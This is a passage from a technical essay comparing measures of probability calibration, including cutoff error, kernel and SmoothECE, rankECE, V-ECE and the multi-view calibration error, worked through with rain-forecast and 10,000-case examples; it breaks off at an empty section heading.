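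A threshold of 0.60 splits the ten rain forecasts from the first section into six lower scores and four higher ones. The lower scores add up to 1.5, and it rained on two of those days, so the first sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The higher scores add up to 3.2, also with two wet days, so the second sum is 3.2 − 2 = 1.2. The squares of the two sums add up to 1.69, and dividing by n² = 100 gives 0.0169. Averaged over all thresholds, the error is 0.0094. A calibrated forecaster with the same scores would get 0.0159 on average, so these forecasts show no sign of miscalibration.

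The sums change only when the threshold passes a score, so the average can be computed without random draws by sorting the cases, keeping running totals, and weighting each result by the gap between neighbouring scores. Sorting takes time proportional to n log n, and the other steps take time proportional to n. The best known algorithm for the smooth calibration error is more complicated and takes time proportional to n log² n.

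It may seem odd that two bins are enough, since wide bins are what allow errors to cancel. But two opposing errors cancel only when the threshold leaves them on the same side, and if their scores are a distance D apart, a share D of all thresholds separates them. Errors therefore count for more the further apart they are, much as they do in the smooth calibration error. Hartline and colleagues make the connection exact by writing each smooth weight function as a combination of step functions, one for each threshold. If S is the smooth calibration error, they prove that

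(2/9) · S² ≤ ATB ≤ 6S.

A version with absolute values instead of squares lies between (2/3)S and 6S, so it approximates S more closely. But unlike the squared version, it isn't truthful.

The averaged two-bin error works well on the example where equal-width bins failed, in which half the cases have a score of 0.92 and half have 0.98. The two groups contribute errors of 0.02 in opposite directions, and thresholds between 0.92 and 0.98 separate them. The population value is 0.06 × 2 × 0.02² = 0.000048, or 48 in a million. The sampling floor, Σ p_i(1 − p_i)/n², is about 5 in a million, so the error would be easy to distinguish from sampling noise.

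In the 10,000-case example, the errors are +0.0036 at 0.65 and −0.0036 at 0.95. Thresholds between the two scores make up 30% of the range, and all the others give zero. The population value is

0.30 × 2 × 0.0036² ≈ 0.000008,

or about 8 in a million, while the sampling floor is about 20 in a million. Subtracting the floor would not help much, because the result for a calibrated model would vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of more than 20 in a million.

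Using many partitions removes the cancellation in this example but not the dilution. When the threshold lies between 0.65 and 0.95, the upper bin contains only the 100 overconfident cases, and their shortfall of 36 events is far larger than the chance variation of about 2. But the lower bin contains 9,900 cases, whose total varies by about 45 events by chance, and the measure adds the two bins' squared errors without adjusting for this difference in chance variation.

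Hartline and colleagues prove that, apart from constant factors, no test can distinguish calibrated models from those with a given smooth calibration error better than theirs does. The smallest error that such a test can reliably detect is of order 1/√n. This limit applies to the hardest populations, so a test aimed at the right 100 cases may still detect their error easily.

### Testable and actionable measures

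A small distance from calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can be described with rain forecasts. Suppose it rains on 75% of days in a town, and a forecaster says 75.1% before every dry day and 74.9% before every wet one. Changing all the forecasts to 75% would make them calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.001. But someone who prepares for rain whenever the forecast is at least 75% will prepare on every dry day and on no wet day.

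Rossellini and colleagues ask that a calibration measure be both testable and actionable. A measure is testable if a finite sample gives a reliable estimate of it in any population, and actionable if a small value guarantees that acting on the scores is nearly as good as acting on some corrected version of them. The exact ECE is actionable but not testable, whereas the distance from calibration is testable, at least in its lower version, but not actionable.

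They propose the cutoff calibration error as a compromise. A doctor rarely needs to distinguish a risk of 73% from one of 74%, but may well need to know whether a patient is above 80%. The measure is the largest total error over any interval of scores:

cutoff error = max |E[(Y − Z) · 1{Z in I}]|, over all intervals I.

To compute the cutoff error, one sorts the cases by score and keeps a running total of outcome minus score, starting from zero. The error is the largest difference between any two points of this total, divided by the number of cases. For the ten rain forecasts, the largest difference comes from the scores from 0.25 to 0.85. These six scores add up to 3.45 and it rained on two of those six days, so the error is 1.45/10 = 0.145.

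The cutoff error is never larger than the exact ECE. Dividing it by an interval's share of cases gives an upper limit on the mean error in that interval. In the 10,000-case example, the cutoff error is 0.0036, so the limit for the 100 cases at 0.95 is 0.0036/0.01 = 0.36, which is their actual error. The same calculation with the exact ECE gave a limit of 0.72.

### What a small cutoff error guarantees

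Suppose a false alarm has a loss of τ and a miss has a loss of 1 − τ. If the scores are correct probabilities, it is best to act whenever the score is at least τ. Rossellini and colleagues prove that this rule's average loss exceeds that of the best rule of the form "act above some cutoff" by at most twice the cutoff error. In the 10,000-case example with τ = 0.8, the rule acts on the 100 cases at 0.95. Acting on them gives an average loss of 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.328, and not acting would give 0.2 × 0.59 = 0.118. The avoidable loss is 0.21 per case, or 0.0021 averaged over all 10,000 cases, which is within the limit of 0.0072.

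The exact ECE gives a stronger guarantee, because it also covers rules that act on some scores but not on higher ones. With τ = 0.67, the best rule in the same example acts on the cases at 0.65 and not on those at 0.95. This lowers the loss by 0.0026 compared with acting on the scores as they are, while the best single cutoff lowers it by 0.0018. Rossellini and colleagues consider the comparison with single cutoffs more realistic, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20% and 50%. That is sensible for weather forecasts but less convincing for a model that may have a faulty range of scores, where such a rule could be exactly the right one for the data.

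The guarantees were tested in 100 simulations, in which a simple S-shaped curve was fitted to 500 cases whose true frequencies followed a mixture of a straight line and a parabola. Models with a small exact ECE or cutoff error made nearly optimal decisions. The distance from calibration was a poor guide to decision quality, and some models with a small distance had clearly avoidable losses.

For estimation from data, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the sample value is within

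(20 + √(2 log(1/δ))) / √n

of the population value. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, that is 0.22, which is far too loose to be useful. The actual noise is much smaller. A calibrated model with the scores of the 10,000-case example would have an average cutoff error of about 0.007, but even that is twice the true value of 0.0036.

Rossellini and colleagues prove that recalibrating with isotonic regression reduces the cutoff error at a rate of 1/√n in every population, whereas Platt scaling can leave a model miscalibrated no matter how much data it has. They also show that any method that guarantees a low exact ECE in every population must give most cases one of a limited number of distinct scores.

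### Guarantees for every kind of decision

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object that the cutoff error covers only corrections that keep the scores in order, which they say leaves out problems such as systematic overconfidence. This claim seems too strong, since overconfidence is usually corrected by pulling all the scores towards the middle, which keeps their order. But the objection holds where the true frequency falls as the score rises, as it does between 0.65 and 0.95 in the 10,000-case example.

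They also prove that no measure can be fully actionable and testable if people act on the exact scores. When all the scores in a sample are different, someone with hindsight can pick the right action for each case separately, so even a calibrated model appears to have led to avoidable losses. They solve this by having people round the scores before acting. Many cases then share each rounded score, and we can use the sample to check whether a different action would have been better for all of them.

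When scores are rounded to a fixed grid, twice the binned ECE is an upper bound on the avoidable loss for every decision whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. However, its sampling error shrinks only as 1/n^(1/3). Bairaktari and colleagues improve on this with the soft-binned calibration decision loss, which rounds each score at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with probabilities that keep the average unchanged, and measures the worst loss over possible decision thresholds. The value of m is a power of two, chosen so that the measured loss is about equal to the rounding step 1/m. Better-calibrated models therefore get finer bins. The sampling error is then close to 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors.

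In the 10,000-case example, the population value is about 0.0039, with steps of 1/256. For anyone who rounds the scores in the same way, the avoidable loss is at most four times that, or about 0.016. In simulations, Bairaktari and colleagues found that their measure tracked avoidable losses even when the best correction changed the order of the scores, while the cutoff error did not. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* proves that a measure based on ranks is also testable and actionable.

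### Averaging over partitions or taking the worst

The table compares each measure's population value in the 10,000-case example with the average value that a calibrated model with the same scores would get on 10,000 cases.

| Measure | Value in the example | Average for a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration error | 0.0011 | at least 0.0036 |
| Interval calibration error | 0.0072 | about 0.036 |
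| Averaged two-bin error | 0.000008 | 0.00002 |
| Same, with absolute values | 0.0022 | about 0.0044 |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.0036 | about 0.007 |

Averaging over partitions and taking the worst interval differ most when opposing errors occur at nearby scores. With scores of 0.499 and 0.501, one threshold in 500 separates the two groups, so the averaged two-bin error is 0.00025. The cutoff error is 0.25, because an interval can contain one group without the other. An average suits someone who regards a change of 0.002 in a score as trivial. The worst interval is safer for someone who acts at a fixed threshold, because such a change can reverse a decision.

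Taking the worst interval does not make small regions easier to find, however. The cutoff error searches every interval, including the one that contains only the 100 overconfident cases, but it compares intervals by their total error, and a wide interval with thousands of cases can easily be off by more than 36 events by chance. Dividing each total by its standard error would put the 100 cases far ahead of any other interval, at about 16 standard errors. But the result would measure the strength of the evidence and would no longer put an upper limit on the loss from acting on the scores, because an error in 1% of cases can add at most 0.01 to the average loss.

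## Measures that use no bins

The cutoff calibration error needs no bins because it comes from a running total over the cases, sorted by score. Other measures avoid bins by comparing pairs of cases with similar scores or by fitting a curve to the outcomes. Many of these still have a setting that plays the same role as the number of bins, such as how much the curve is smoothed.

### Cumulative differences

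Sort the n cases by score and let C_k be the total of outcome minus score over the first k of them, divided by n:

C_k = (1/n) Σ (y_i − z_i), summed over the k lowest scores.

For a calibrated model, C_k moves away from zero only by chance. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, recommend summarizing this curve by its largest distance from zero (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic) or by its range, the highest value minus the lowest (the Kuiper statistic). The range equals the cutoff error. Błasiok and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues with a calibration measure of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov type.

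For the ten rain forecasts, the maximum is 0.080, reached after the ninth forecast, and the range is the cutoff error of 0.145. To judge these values, one needs the standard deviation of the final total for a calibrated model,

σ = (1/n) √(Σ z_i(1 − z_i)).

In large samples, a calibrated model has an average maximum of about 1.25σ and an average range of about 1.60σ. Here σ is 0.126, so those averages are about 0.16 and 0.20, and both results are below them.

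Cumulative measures give the analyst nothing to tune. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues consider this especially important for regulators, since nobody can improve a result by changing the bins. In their simulations with 16 cases per bin, calibrated and miscalibrated data had nearly the same binned error, because the error that sampling noise alone produces does not shrink as the sample grows if the bins stay that small. The cumulative measures separated the two easily. The comparison is rather unfair to binning, because an analyst with more data would normally put more cases in each bin.

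Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues' results on ImageNet are more persuasive. They ran a standard network, ResNet18, on the training images and examined several classes of about 1,300 images each. For night snakes, the equal-count ECE varied from roughly 0.1 to 0.35 depending on the number of bins. They weight bins by width, so these values differ from the usual ECE. The maximum cumulative difference was 0.081, or 6.6σ, which is clear evidence of miscalibration. The range was almost the same, at 0.083, so nearly all of the error was in one direction. For sidewinder rattlesnakes, the maximum was 0.071 and the range 0.108, which points to errors in both directions. For all 1.28 million images together, the binned ECE was fairly stable between 8 and 1,024 bins, and they accept that it could be a decent measure there.

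In the 10,000-case example, the curve stays flat over the calibrated cases, rises by 0.0036 over the 900 cases at 0.65, and falls by 0.0036 over the 100 cases at 0.95. The maximum and the range are therefore both 0.0036. Neither detects the error, because σ is about 0.0045 and a calibrated model with the same scores would have an average maximum of 0.0057 and an average range of 0.0073.

A plot of the curve is more useful. If the horizontal axis is the share of cases, the slope is the average residual, so the last 1% of the plot has a slope of −0.36. The curve drops by 0.0036 over those 100 cases, while chance would move a calibrated model's curve by only about 0.0002. A reader who enlarged that corner would see the drop.

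### Kernel calibration error

A bin treats all the cases inside it as equally similar and ignores similarity to cases outside it. Kernel measures replace this sharp division with a weight K that falls gradually as two scores move apart:

kernel error² = (1/n²) Σ (y_i − z_i)(y_j − z_j) K(z_i, z_j), summed over all i and j.

The product is positive when the model erred in the same direction on both cases. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain introduced the measure in 2018 as a penalty for training networks, and Widmann and colleagues based tests of calibration on it in 2019.

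A common choice of K is the Laplace kernel, exp(−|z_i − z_j|/h), where the bandwidth h sets how far apart two scores can be and still count as similar. Błasiok and colleagues prove that with h = 1 the kernel error is at least a third of the smooth calibration error and at most the square root of the lower distance from calibration, so the measure is consistent. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(z_i − z_j)²), does not give a consistent measure. For any small ε, Błasiok and colleagues construct a population whose smooth calibration error is at least of the order of some fixed power of ε, while its Gaussian kernel error is at most of the order of exp(−1/ε).

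The difference comes from how much weight each kernel gives to errors that alternate quickly. We can write any pattern of errors along the scores as a sum of waves, and the squared kernel error is then a weighted sum of their squared sizes. For a wave of frequency ω, the weight is proportional to 1/(1 + ω²) with the Laplace kernel and to exp(−ω²/4) with the Gaussian. A wave with five cycles between 0 and 1 has ω ≈ 31. Its weight is about 0.001 times that of a very slow wave with the Laplace kernel, and less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ times with the Gaussian. Errors in real models usually include some slow waves too, so a Gaussian measure will rarely miss all of the error, but a small value doesn't guarantee a small distance from calibration.

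Błasiok and colleagues also found that the Laplace kernel error is closely related to random binning. Suppose we draw a bin width w at random with density w·exp(−w), shift the grid by a random amount, and square the total error in each bin. On average, the sum of these squares divided by n² equals the squared kernel error with h = 1, because two scores a distance D apart share a bin with probability exp(−D), which is the kernel's weight. Most of the widths exceed 1, so the grid usually splits the scores into at most two bins, and the result is similar to the averaged two-bin error.

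In the 10,000-case example, the squared Laplace error with h = 1 is about 7 in a million, close to the 8 in a million for the averaged two-bin error. A calibrated model would average about 21 in a million.

A smaller bandwidth makes the error much easier to detect. If we leave out the terms that pair a case with itself, as in the debiased squared error, a calibrated model averages zero. With h = 1, the error in the example is still about 7 in a million, while a calibrated model's result would have a standard deviation of about 25 in a million. With h = 0.01, the error rises to 26 in a million and the standard deviation falls to about 5. The narrow kernel keeps the two faulty groups apart but still uses every pair within each group, including more than 400,000 pairs in the group at 0.65. But an analyst who didn't know about the faulty groups would have no reason to choose 0.01, and trying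 many bandwidths until one gives a large result is no better than searching through bins.

### SmoothECE

SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, sets its bandwidth automatically. As Lane describes it, the method smooths the residuals with a Gaussian kernel, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the range of scores, and then averages their absolute values. It uses the bandwidth that equals the resulting average, so a model with larger errors gets more smoothing.

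This rule works well on the model with scores of 0.499 and 0.501, whose exact ECE is 0.499. At a bandwidth of 0.02, the two errors overlap almost completely and the smoothed error is also 0.02, so SmoothECE is 0.02. This is still 20 times the distance from calibration, but much closer to that distance than the exact ECE is. In the 10,000-case example, the opposing errors are 0.30 apart and the bandwidth is 0.0072, so they don't cancel and SmoothECE equals the exact ECE of 0.0072.

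Sampling noise is again the problem. By a rough calculation, the example would average about 0.017 on 10,000 cases, and a calibrated model with the same scores would average about 0.013. A reader who saw only the first figure could easily mistake it for ordinary noise.

The same smoothing can produce a reliability diagram with a continuous curve. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) uses one with a fixed bandwidth of 0.1 and finds that it mostly agrees with the binned diagram. Even with that much smoothing, the curve in the 10,000-case example would be at about 0.60 for a score of 0.95, close to the true value of 0.59. The gap between 0.95 and 0.60 would be obvious, although the curve would be very thin there. SmoothECE diagrams use thickness to show how many cases have each score.

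*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found these diagrams less helpful for choosing between recalibration methods. The diagrams revealed one method's problems but made histogram binning and isotonic regression hard to compare, because they did not show how informative the recalibrated scores were. The plots also used only 5,000 test cases to save memory. A sample that size would contain about 50 of the 100 overconfident cases in our example.

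### Products of neighbouring errors

Chatterjee and Barber avoid a bandwidth by comparing each case only with the next one in sorted order. Suppose two cases have the same score Z and independent outcomes Y and Y′. Each error has an average of r(Z), so

E[(Y − Z)(Y′ − Z)] = E[r(Z)²],

which is the squared version of the exact ECE. Two scores are rarely identical, but in a large sample neighbouring scores are nearly so. If a_i is outcome minus score for the i-th case in sorted order, their measure is

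rankECE = (1/n) · (a_1·a_2 + a_2·a_3 + … + a_(n−1)·a_n).

The errors of the first three rain forecasts are −0.05, −0.10 and 0.80, so the first two products of neighboring errors are 0.005 and −0.08. All nine products add up to −1.1975, which gives a rankECE of −0.12. The debiased squared error with five bins of two cases was −0.131. That estimate used every other product, while rankECE uses all nine, so rankECE is effectively a debiased binned error with the smallest possible bins.

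### How close rankECE comes to the exact error

Let r_i be the residual at the i-th score. Given the scores, each product of neighbouring errors has an expected value of r_i·r_(i+1), and simple algebra gives

Σ r_i² − Σ r_i·r_(i+1) = ½ Σ (r_i − r_(i+1))² + ½ (r_1² + r_n²).

The right side can't be negative, so rankECE is on average no larger than the exact squared ECE. It is much smaller only if the residual often changes sharply between neighbouring scores. Let V be the total size of the residual's rises and falls along the range of scores. Since residuals lie between −1 and 1, the right side is at most V + 1, and the average shortfall of rankECE is at most (V + 1)/n. In the 10,000-case example, V is 0.44, so the shortfall is below 0.00015. The exact squared ECE is 0.00144 and rankECE averages 0.00143, so cancellation lowers it very little.

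Chatterjee and Barber also prove that, with at least four cases, the average of rankECE is zero only for a calibrated model. For any division of the scores into K intervals,

average rankECE ≥ population binned squared error − 4K/n.

Apart from the last term, rankECE therefore captures at least as much error as any set of bins. That term can matter in moderate samples. With ten bins and 10,000 cases it is 0.004, which is more than the whole squared error in our example.

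They illustrate the advantage with a residual that alternates between +0.2 and −0.2. The scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, with 25 complete waves and 2,000 cases. The exact squared error is 0.04. Each of ten equal-count bins contains two and a half waves, so most of the error cancels and the binned squared error is only 0.0016. Neighbouring cases nearly always lie in the same half-wave of about 40 cases, so rankECE averages about 0.038. The cumulative measures do badly because the running total returns to zero after every wave. Its range is 0.004, well below a σ of about 0.010.

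RankECE also fails if the residual alternates between positive and negative over distances much shorter than the gaps between scores. With 20,000 waves and 2,000 cases, RankECE would average at most 0.0002. No estimator of the squared ECE works for every population, so RankECE must fail for some.

### Low bias but high variance

Chatterjee and Barber simulated nine curves for the true frequency, from a straight line to rapid oscillations. On average, RankECE was consistently closer to the exact squared error than the binned estimates, whose accuracy depended on the rule for the number of bins. The results were similar for the four language models classifying Amazon and Yelp reviews. The debiased reference value for the reviews was also computed with bins, so it could not include error that cancelled within a bin.

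These comparisons average 100 samples for each setting, so they show that rankECE has little bias, but not how far a single result may be from the truth. For a calibrated model, its standard deviation is about

√(average of z²(1 − z)² / n).

With evenly spread scores and 1,000 cases, that is 0.0058, about seven times the 0.0008 of the debiased squared error with ten bins. Comparing each outcome with at most two others gives rankECE its fine resolution but also makes it noisier. A calibrated model could easily get a rankECE of 0.0058 on 1,000 cases, and the square root of that, 0.076, would look like a serious error.

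Dividing rankECE by this standard deviation gives a test statistic that is approximately standard normal for a calibrated model, so a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level. In the 10,000-case example, the standard deviation is 0.0021 and the statistic averages only 0.0014/0.0021, or about 0.7. The average would reach 1.645 with almost 60,000 cases.

In simulations, the statistic detected miscalibration about as often as the full kernel test of Widmann and colleagues. With 500 cases, it took about 0.025 milliseconds, while the kernel test, which has to resample the data to find its threshold, took about 60. However, the simulated errors were large or covered much of the range of scores, so the results give little evidence of how well the statistic detects miscalibration confined to a small part of that range.

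Tied scores need the same care as with equal-count bins. In the example of a hundred days with an 80% forecast, eighty of them wet, listing the dry days first gives a rankECE of 0.15. Chatterjee and Barber break ties at random or use a formula that averages over every possible order. The formula gives −0.0016 here, close to zero, as it should be for a calibrated forecast.

### Replacing bins with a fitted recalibrator

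Another approach is to fit a curve that predicts the true frequency from the score, then measure the curve's distance from the diagonal. *Calibrate* (2022) does this for reliability diagrams, using a boosted model that adds up many small corrections. On a breast cancer dataset, going from 8 to 10 bins changed the ordinary diagram considerably, whereas varying the fitted curve's main setting hardly changed the curve. The paper calculates an ECE as the area between the curve and the diagonal. This gives every part of the scale equal weight, however few cases it contains, whereas the usual ECE averages over cases.

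A flexible curve also follows the noise in the outcomes, which inflates its distance from the diagonal if one measures the error on the same data. Binned ECE has this problem because it fits a step function to the test outcomes. *V-ECE* avoids it by fitting a recalibrator on four fifths of the cases, evaluating it on the rest, and repeating this so that every case is held out once. For the absolute error with yes/no events, the estimate is

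average of s_i · (y_i − z_i),

where s_i is 1 if the recalibrator would raise the score and −1 if it would lower it. Given the score, each term averages either |r(z)| or −|r(z)|, depending on whether the recalibrator moves the score in the right direction. So on average the estimate cannot exceed the exact ECE. Each mistake in direction costs twice the residual at that score.

The recalibrator therefore only has to move each score in the right direction. Suppose the event happens in 76% of the cases with a score of 0.80, and the recalibrator changes that score to 0.79. The estimate for those cases still averages 0.04, the full calibration error. The squared version compares squared losses instead, and it recovers only 0.04² − 0.03² = 0.0007 of the true squared error of 0.0016.

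Even a crude recalibrator can detect miscalibration that the corresponding binned ECE misses. In the 10,000-case example, histogram binning with ten equal-count bins gives all 1,000 cases in the top bin a new score of about 0.68. This raises the scores at 0.65 and lowers those at 0.95. Both changes are in the right direction, and the estimate averages about 0.0072. The binned ECE with the same bins is zero because it compares 0.68 with the bin's mean score rather than with each case's own score. However, the held-out average has a standard deviation of about 0.0045, so 0.0072 would not be convincing evidence of miscalibration.

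### How V-ECE compares with equal-count bins

To test estimators against known calibration errors, *V-ECE* starts from the scores of 176 real binary classifiers. For each classifier, a separate model learns the relation between score and outcome. The researchers draw new outcomes from that relation, so they can calculate the exact calibration error. The median error was 0.012. The default V-ECE uses temperature scaling followed by a correction from boosted decision trees, and takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 cases.

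V-ECE estimated the absolute error most accurately when it used Beta calibration, a simpler recalibrator. The default version was statistically tied with the ordinary ECE in fifteen equal-count bins and significantly more accurate than SmoothECE and ten other estimators. For the squared error, the default version was the most accurate estimator, significantly better than the debiased binned estimate, but its median estimate was only 37% of the true value, compared with 84% for the absolute error.

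The tie suggests that equal-count bins are a reasonable choice for estimating the overall absolute error of typical classifiers. The two estimators err differently, though. Most methods that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of the tests, while the V-ECE variants did so in 13% to 34%. Methods fitted on the test data still ranked the eight models for each dataset by absolute error better, perhaps because a similar upward bias in every model's estimate doesn't change their order.

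The benchmark can't show how well V-ECE finds a small faulty region. Its true errors come from a fitted model, which may smooth such a region away, and many of the binary classifiers were already well calibrated. The choice of recalibrator matters most when the faulty region is small. A boosted model could learn that scores near 0.95 are too high, but temperature scaling applies a single adjustment to every score and might move those scores in the wrong direction.

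### What remains without bins

The table gives the values for the 10,000-case example. The third column is for a calibrated model with the same scores, and it gives the standard deviation (SD) of any measure that averages zero.

| Measure | Value in the example | Calibrated model | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum cumulative difference | 0.0036 | average 0.0057 | none |
| Range of cumulative differences | 0.0036 | average 0.0073 | none |
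| Squared Laplace error, h = 1 | 0.000007 | average 0.000021 | bandwidth |
| Same, h = 0.01, without self-pairs | 0.000026 | SD 0.000005 | bandwidth |
| SmoothECE | 0.0072 | average about 0.013 | set by its own rule |
| rankECE | 0.0014 | SD 0.0021 | none |
| V-ECE | 0.0072 if directions are right | SD 0.0045 | recalibrator |

SmoothECE, rankECE and V-ECE with a suitable recalibrator nearly eliminate cancellation here. The cumulative measures and the wide kernel only reduce it, since opposing errors that are close together can still offset each other. But all of these measures average or sum errors over the whole dataset, so the 100 overconfident cases have to stand out against the noise from 9,900 others. Only the narrow kernel detects the problem clearly, and it depends on a well-chosen bandwidth.

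Limiting the data to the relevant scores helps more than changing the measure. On only the 100 cases with a score of 0.95, rankECE averages 0.128, and its standard deviation for a calibrated model is about 0.005. The statistic that was 0.7 on the full dataset rises to about 27.

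## The multi-view calibration error and what random partitions detect

An analyst who doesn't know which scores are faulty can't limit the data to them, but can divide the same cases in many different ways, measure the error each time and average the results. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed such a measure, the multi-view calibration error (MVCE), in *MBCT*. Most of them worked at Alibaba, which needs accurate click probabilities to decide which advertisement to show.

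### From one partition to many

Huang and colleagues start from the problem that an equal-count ECE can miss errors that cancel within a bin, because it checks only one kind of partition. They argue that a good model should have an error near zero under any partition if each group has enough cases. The more partitions a model passes, the closer it should be to perfect calibration.

This is stricter than calibration as defined at the start. The forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated, but if winters in that town are wetter than summers, dividing the days by season will show a gap in both groups. Only a model that gives every case its true probability given the full input passes all such tests, and Huang and colleagues define the true calibration error as the distance from that ideal. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) describes a similar requirement, adversarial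 group calibration, for every sufficiently large subset of inputs. Both versions require choosing the groups without looking at the outcomes, since a group of only rainy days would make any honest forecaster look wrong.

For r partitions, where partition i has t_i bins and gap_ij is the gap in its j-th bin, the measure is

MVCE = ( (1/r) Σ_i ( (1/t_i) Σ_j gap_ij )^p )^(1/p).

If a partition's bins have equal counts, the inner average is the binned ECE of that partition. The outer average combines the partitions and is an ordinary mean when p = 1. If the only partition comes from sorting the scores, the MVCE is the usual equal-count ECE.

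The formula does not specify which partitions to use. Huang and colleagues shuffle the cases, cut the shuffled list into bins of equal count, and repeat this 100 times. Because the cases are shuffled instead of sorted by score, a bin no longer contains cases with similar scores.

### Calibration trees

Huang and colleagues used the MVCE both to evaluate models and to build a recalibration method, Multiple Boosting Calibration Trees (MBCT). A tree divides the cases into smaller and smaller groups and corrects the scores separately in each. It grows as follows:

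1. For each available feature, such as the website or the type of device, divide the cases by the value of that feature. The score itself, cut into 100 equal-width ranges, also counts as a feature.
2. In each group, multiply the scores by a constant that brings their mean into line with the observed frequency. A group with a mean score of 0.04 and a click rate of 0.05 gets a factor of 1.25.
3. Calculate the MVCE of the corrected scores and keep the feature that gives the lowest value. Then repeat the process within each group.

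A branch stops growing after five levels, when its groups become too small, or when another split would raise the MVCE. The method can add as many as eight trees, each correcting the error left by the earlier ones.

Since the corrections depend on features, two cases with the same original score can get different corrected scores. The trees can therefore improve the order of the cases, which Platt scaling and similar methods can't do. A common measure of order is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The table compares the trees with the original models and with the best result from five other recalibration methods.

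| Dataset | MVCE, original | MVCE, best other method | MVCE, trees | AUC, original | AUC, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba ad clicks | 0.00394 | 0.00371 | 0.00368 | 0.779 | 0.787 |
| Porto Seguro (insurance claims) | 0.00619 | 0.00597 | 0.00586 | 0.629 | 0.631 |
| Avazu (mobile ad clicks) | 0.00976 | 0.00787 | 0.00780 | 0.719 | 0.742 |

The trees had the lowest MVCE on all three datasets, but the margin over the next best method was only about 1% on the two sets of ad clicks and 2% on the insurance claims.

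The online test gave much larger differences. Huang and colleagues ran the original model, isotonic regression and the trees side by side for 15 days, each on 3% of the traffic of an advertising system. Compared with the original model, the trees raised the click rate by 22.1% and revenue per impression by 8.4%, while isotonic regression raised them by 8.8% and 4.5%. The system gives each slot to the ad with the highest product of bid and predicted click rate, so prediction errors affect which ads people see.

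These commercial results are impressive, but they are poor evidence that the MVCE measures calibration well. The trees also raised the online AUC by 5.7%, compared with 0.3% for isotonic regression, and Huang and colleagues link the extra clicks to better ordering. A recalibrator that uses features can help an advertising system even if the measure used to build it is poor.

### What a random bin measures

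Let a be outcome minus score for a single case, and let δ be the average of a over the whole dataset. This average is the overall bias, the amount by which the event rate exceeds the mean score. The average of a² is the Brier score, S, so the variance of a is S − δ². If we draw m cases at random into a bin, their mean error therefore has

average δ and standard deviation √((S − δ²)/m).

So each random bin estimates the overall bias, with some noise. Neither δ nor S depends on which scores the errors occur at, and for bins of a reasonable size these two numbers determine the MVCE almost completely. If the overall bias is large compared with the noise, the MVCE is close to |δ|. If the overall bias is zero, then

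MVCE ≈ 0.80 · √(S/m),

because a normal variable centred on zero has an average absolute value of about 0.80 standard deviations. More shuffles make this value more precise but do not bring it closer to zero, since each gap becomes positive before it enters the average.

Suppose half the cases score 0.1 but the event happens in 30% of them, and the other half score 0.9 but it happens in 70%. The model is off by 0.20 at both scores, and sorted bins give an ECE of 0.20. A random bin of 1,000 cases contains about 500 from each half, so underprediction in one half offsets overprediction in the other. The mix varies by about 16 cases from bin to bin, which moves the bin's mean error by about 0.006, while random variation in the outcomes moves it by about 0.014. Together they give an MVCE of about 0.013.

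A calibrated predictor would give the same two groups scores of 0.3 and 0.7, and its MVCE would be about 0.012. The two predictors' MVCEs differ slightly because their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.21. Larger bins don't help tell the predictors apart, because with 10,000 cases per bin the MVCEs are 0.0040 and 0.0037.

In the 10,000-case example, the opposing errors also leave an overall bias of zero. With random bins of 1,000, the MVCE averages 0.01154 for the miscalibrated model and 0.01148 for a calibrated one with the same scores, a difference too small for any realistic test to detect.

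A shuffle could put the cases in sorted order by chance. With 20 cases, half scoring 0.1 and half 0.9, two bins of ten separate the two scores about once in 92,000 shuffles. With thousands of cases, this will never happen in practice.

Subtracting the mean score from the event rate gives the overall bias. This requires no bins and uses all the cases at once, so it is much less noisy than an average of absolute gaps in small groups.

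### What the reported values contain

The Porto Seguro results show how much of an MVCE can be noise. The task is to predict whether a driver will file an insurance claim within a year. According to OpenML's *porto-seguro* (2019), a public copy of the data, 21,694 of 595,212 drivers did so, or 3.64%. Huang and colleagues used bins of 800 cases. If the test cases had the same claim rate, a calibrated model that hardly separated one driver from another would have a sampling floor of about

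0.80 · √(0.0364 · 0.9636 / 800) = 0.0053.

The models here are only slightly better than that at separating drivers, so their floor should be nearly the same. The reported values range from 0.00586 for the trees to 0.00619 for the original model, so 85% to 90% of each is probably noise. An overall bias of 0.004 would raise the floor to 0.0062 even if the model had no other error. We can't tell from these figures whether the model's high-risk drivers filed more claims than its low-risk ones.

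On the Alibaba data, the trees' MVCE was 0.8% lower than the best other method's. If neither had any overall bias, this would correspond to a Brier score about 1.6% lower. The trees' higher AUC also suggests that they made the predictions more informative, which lowers the Brier score without necessarily improving calibration. Huang and colleagues found that the trees had the lowest MVCE at every bin size they tried, on all three datasets, but that isn't much of an additional check, because for unbiased models, changing the bin size multiplies every MVCE by about the same factor without changing their order.

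The same formula may explain why the MVCE worked well for growing trees. Huang and colleagues compared it with the equal-count ECE and the error from the monotonic sweep, and the MVCE gave better results on all three datasets. Once each group's scores have been multiplied by the right constant, the overall bias is zero, so the split with the lowest MVCE is roughly the one with the lowest Brier score. Minimizing squared error is a standard way to grow regression trees. Splitting on the features separated groups with different errors, and a plain Brier score might have worked just as well without shuffling.

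### The simulation with a known error

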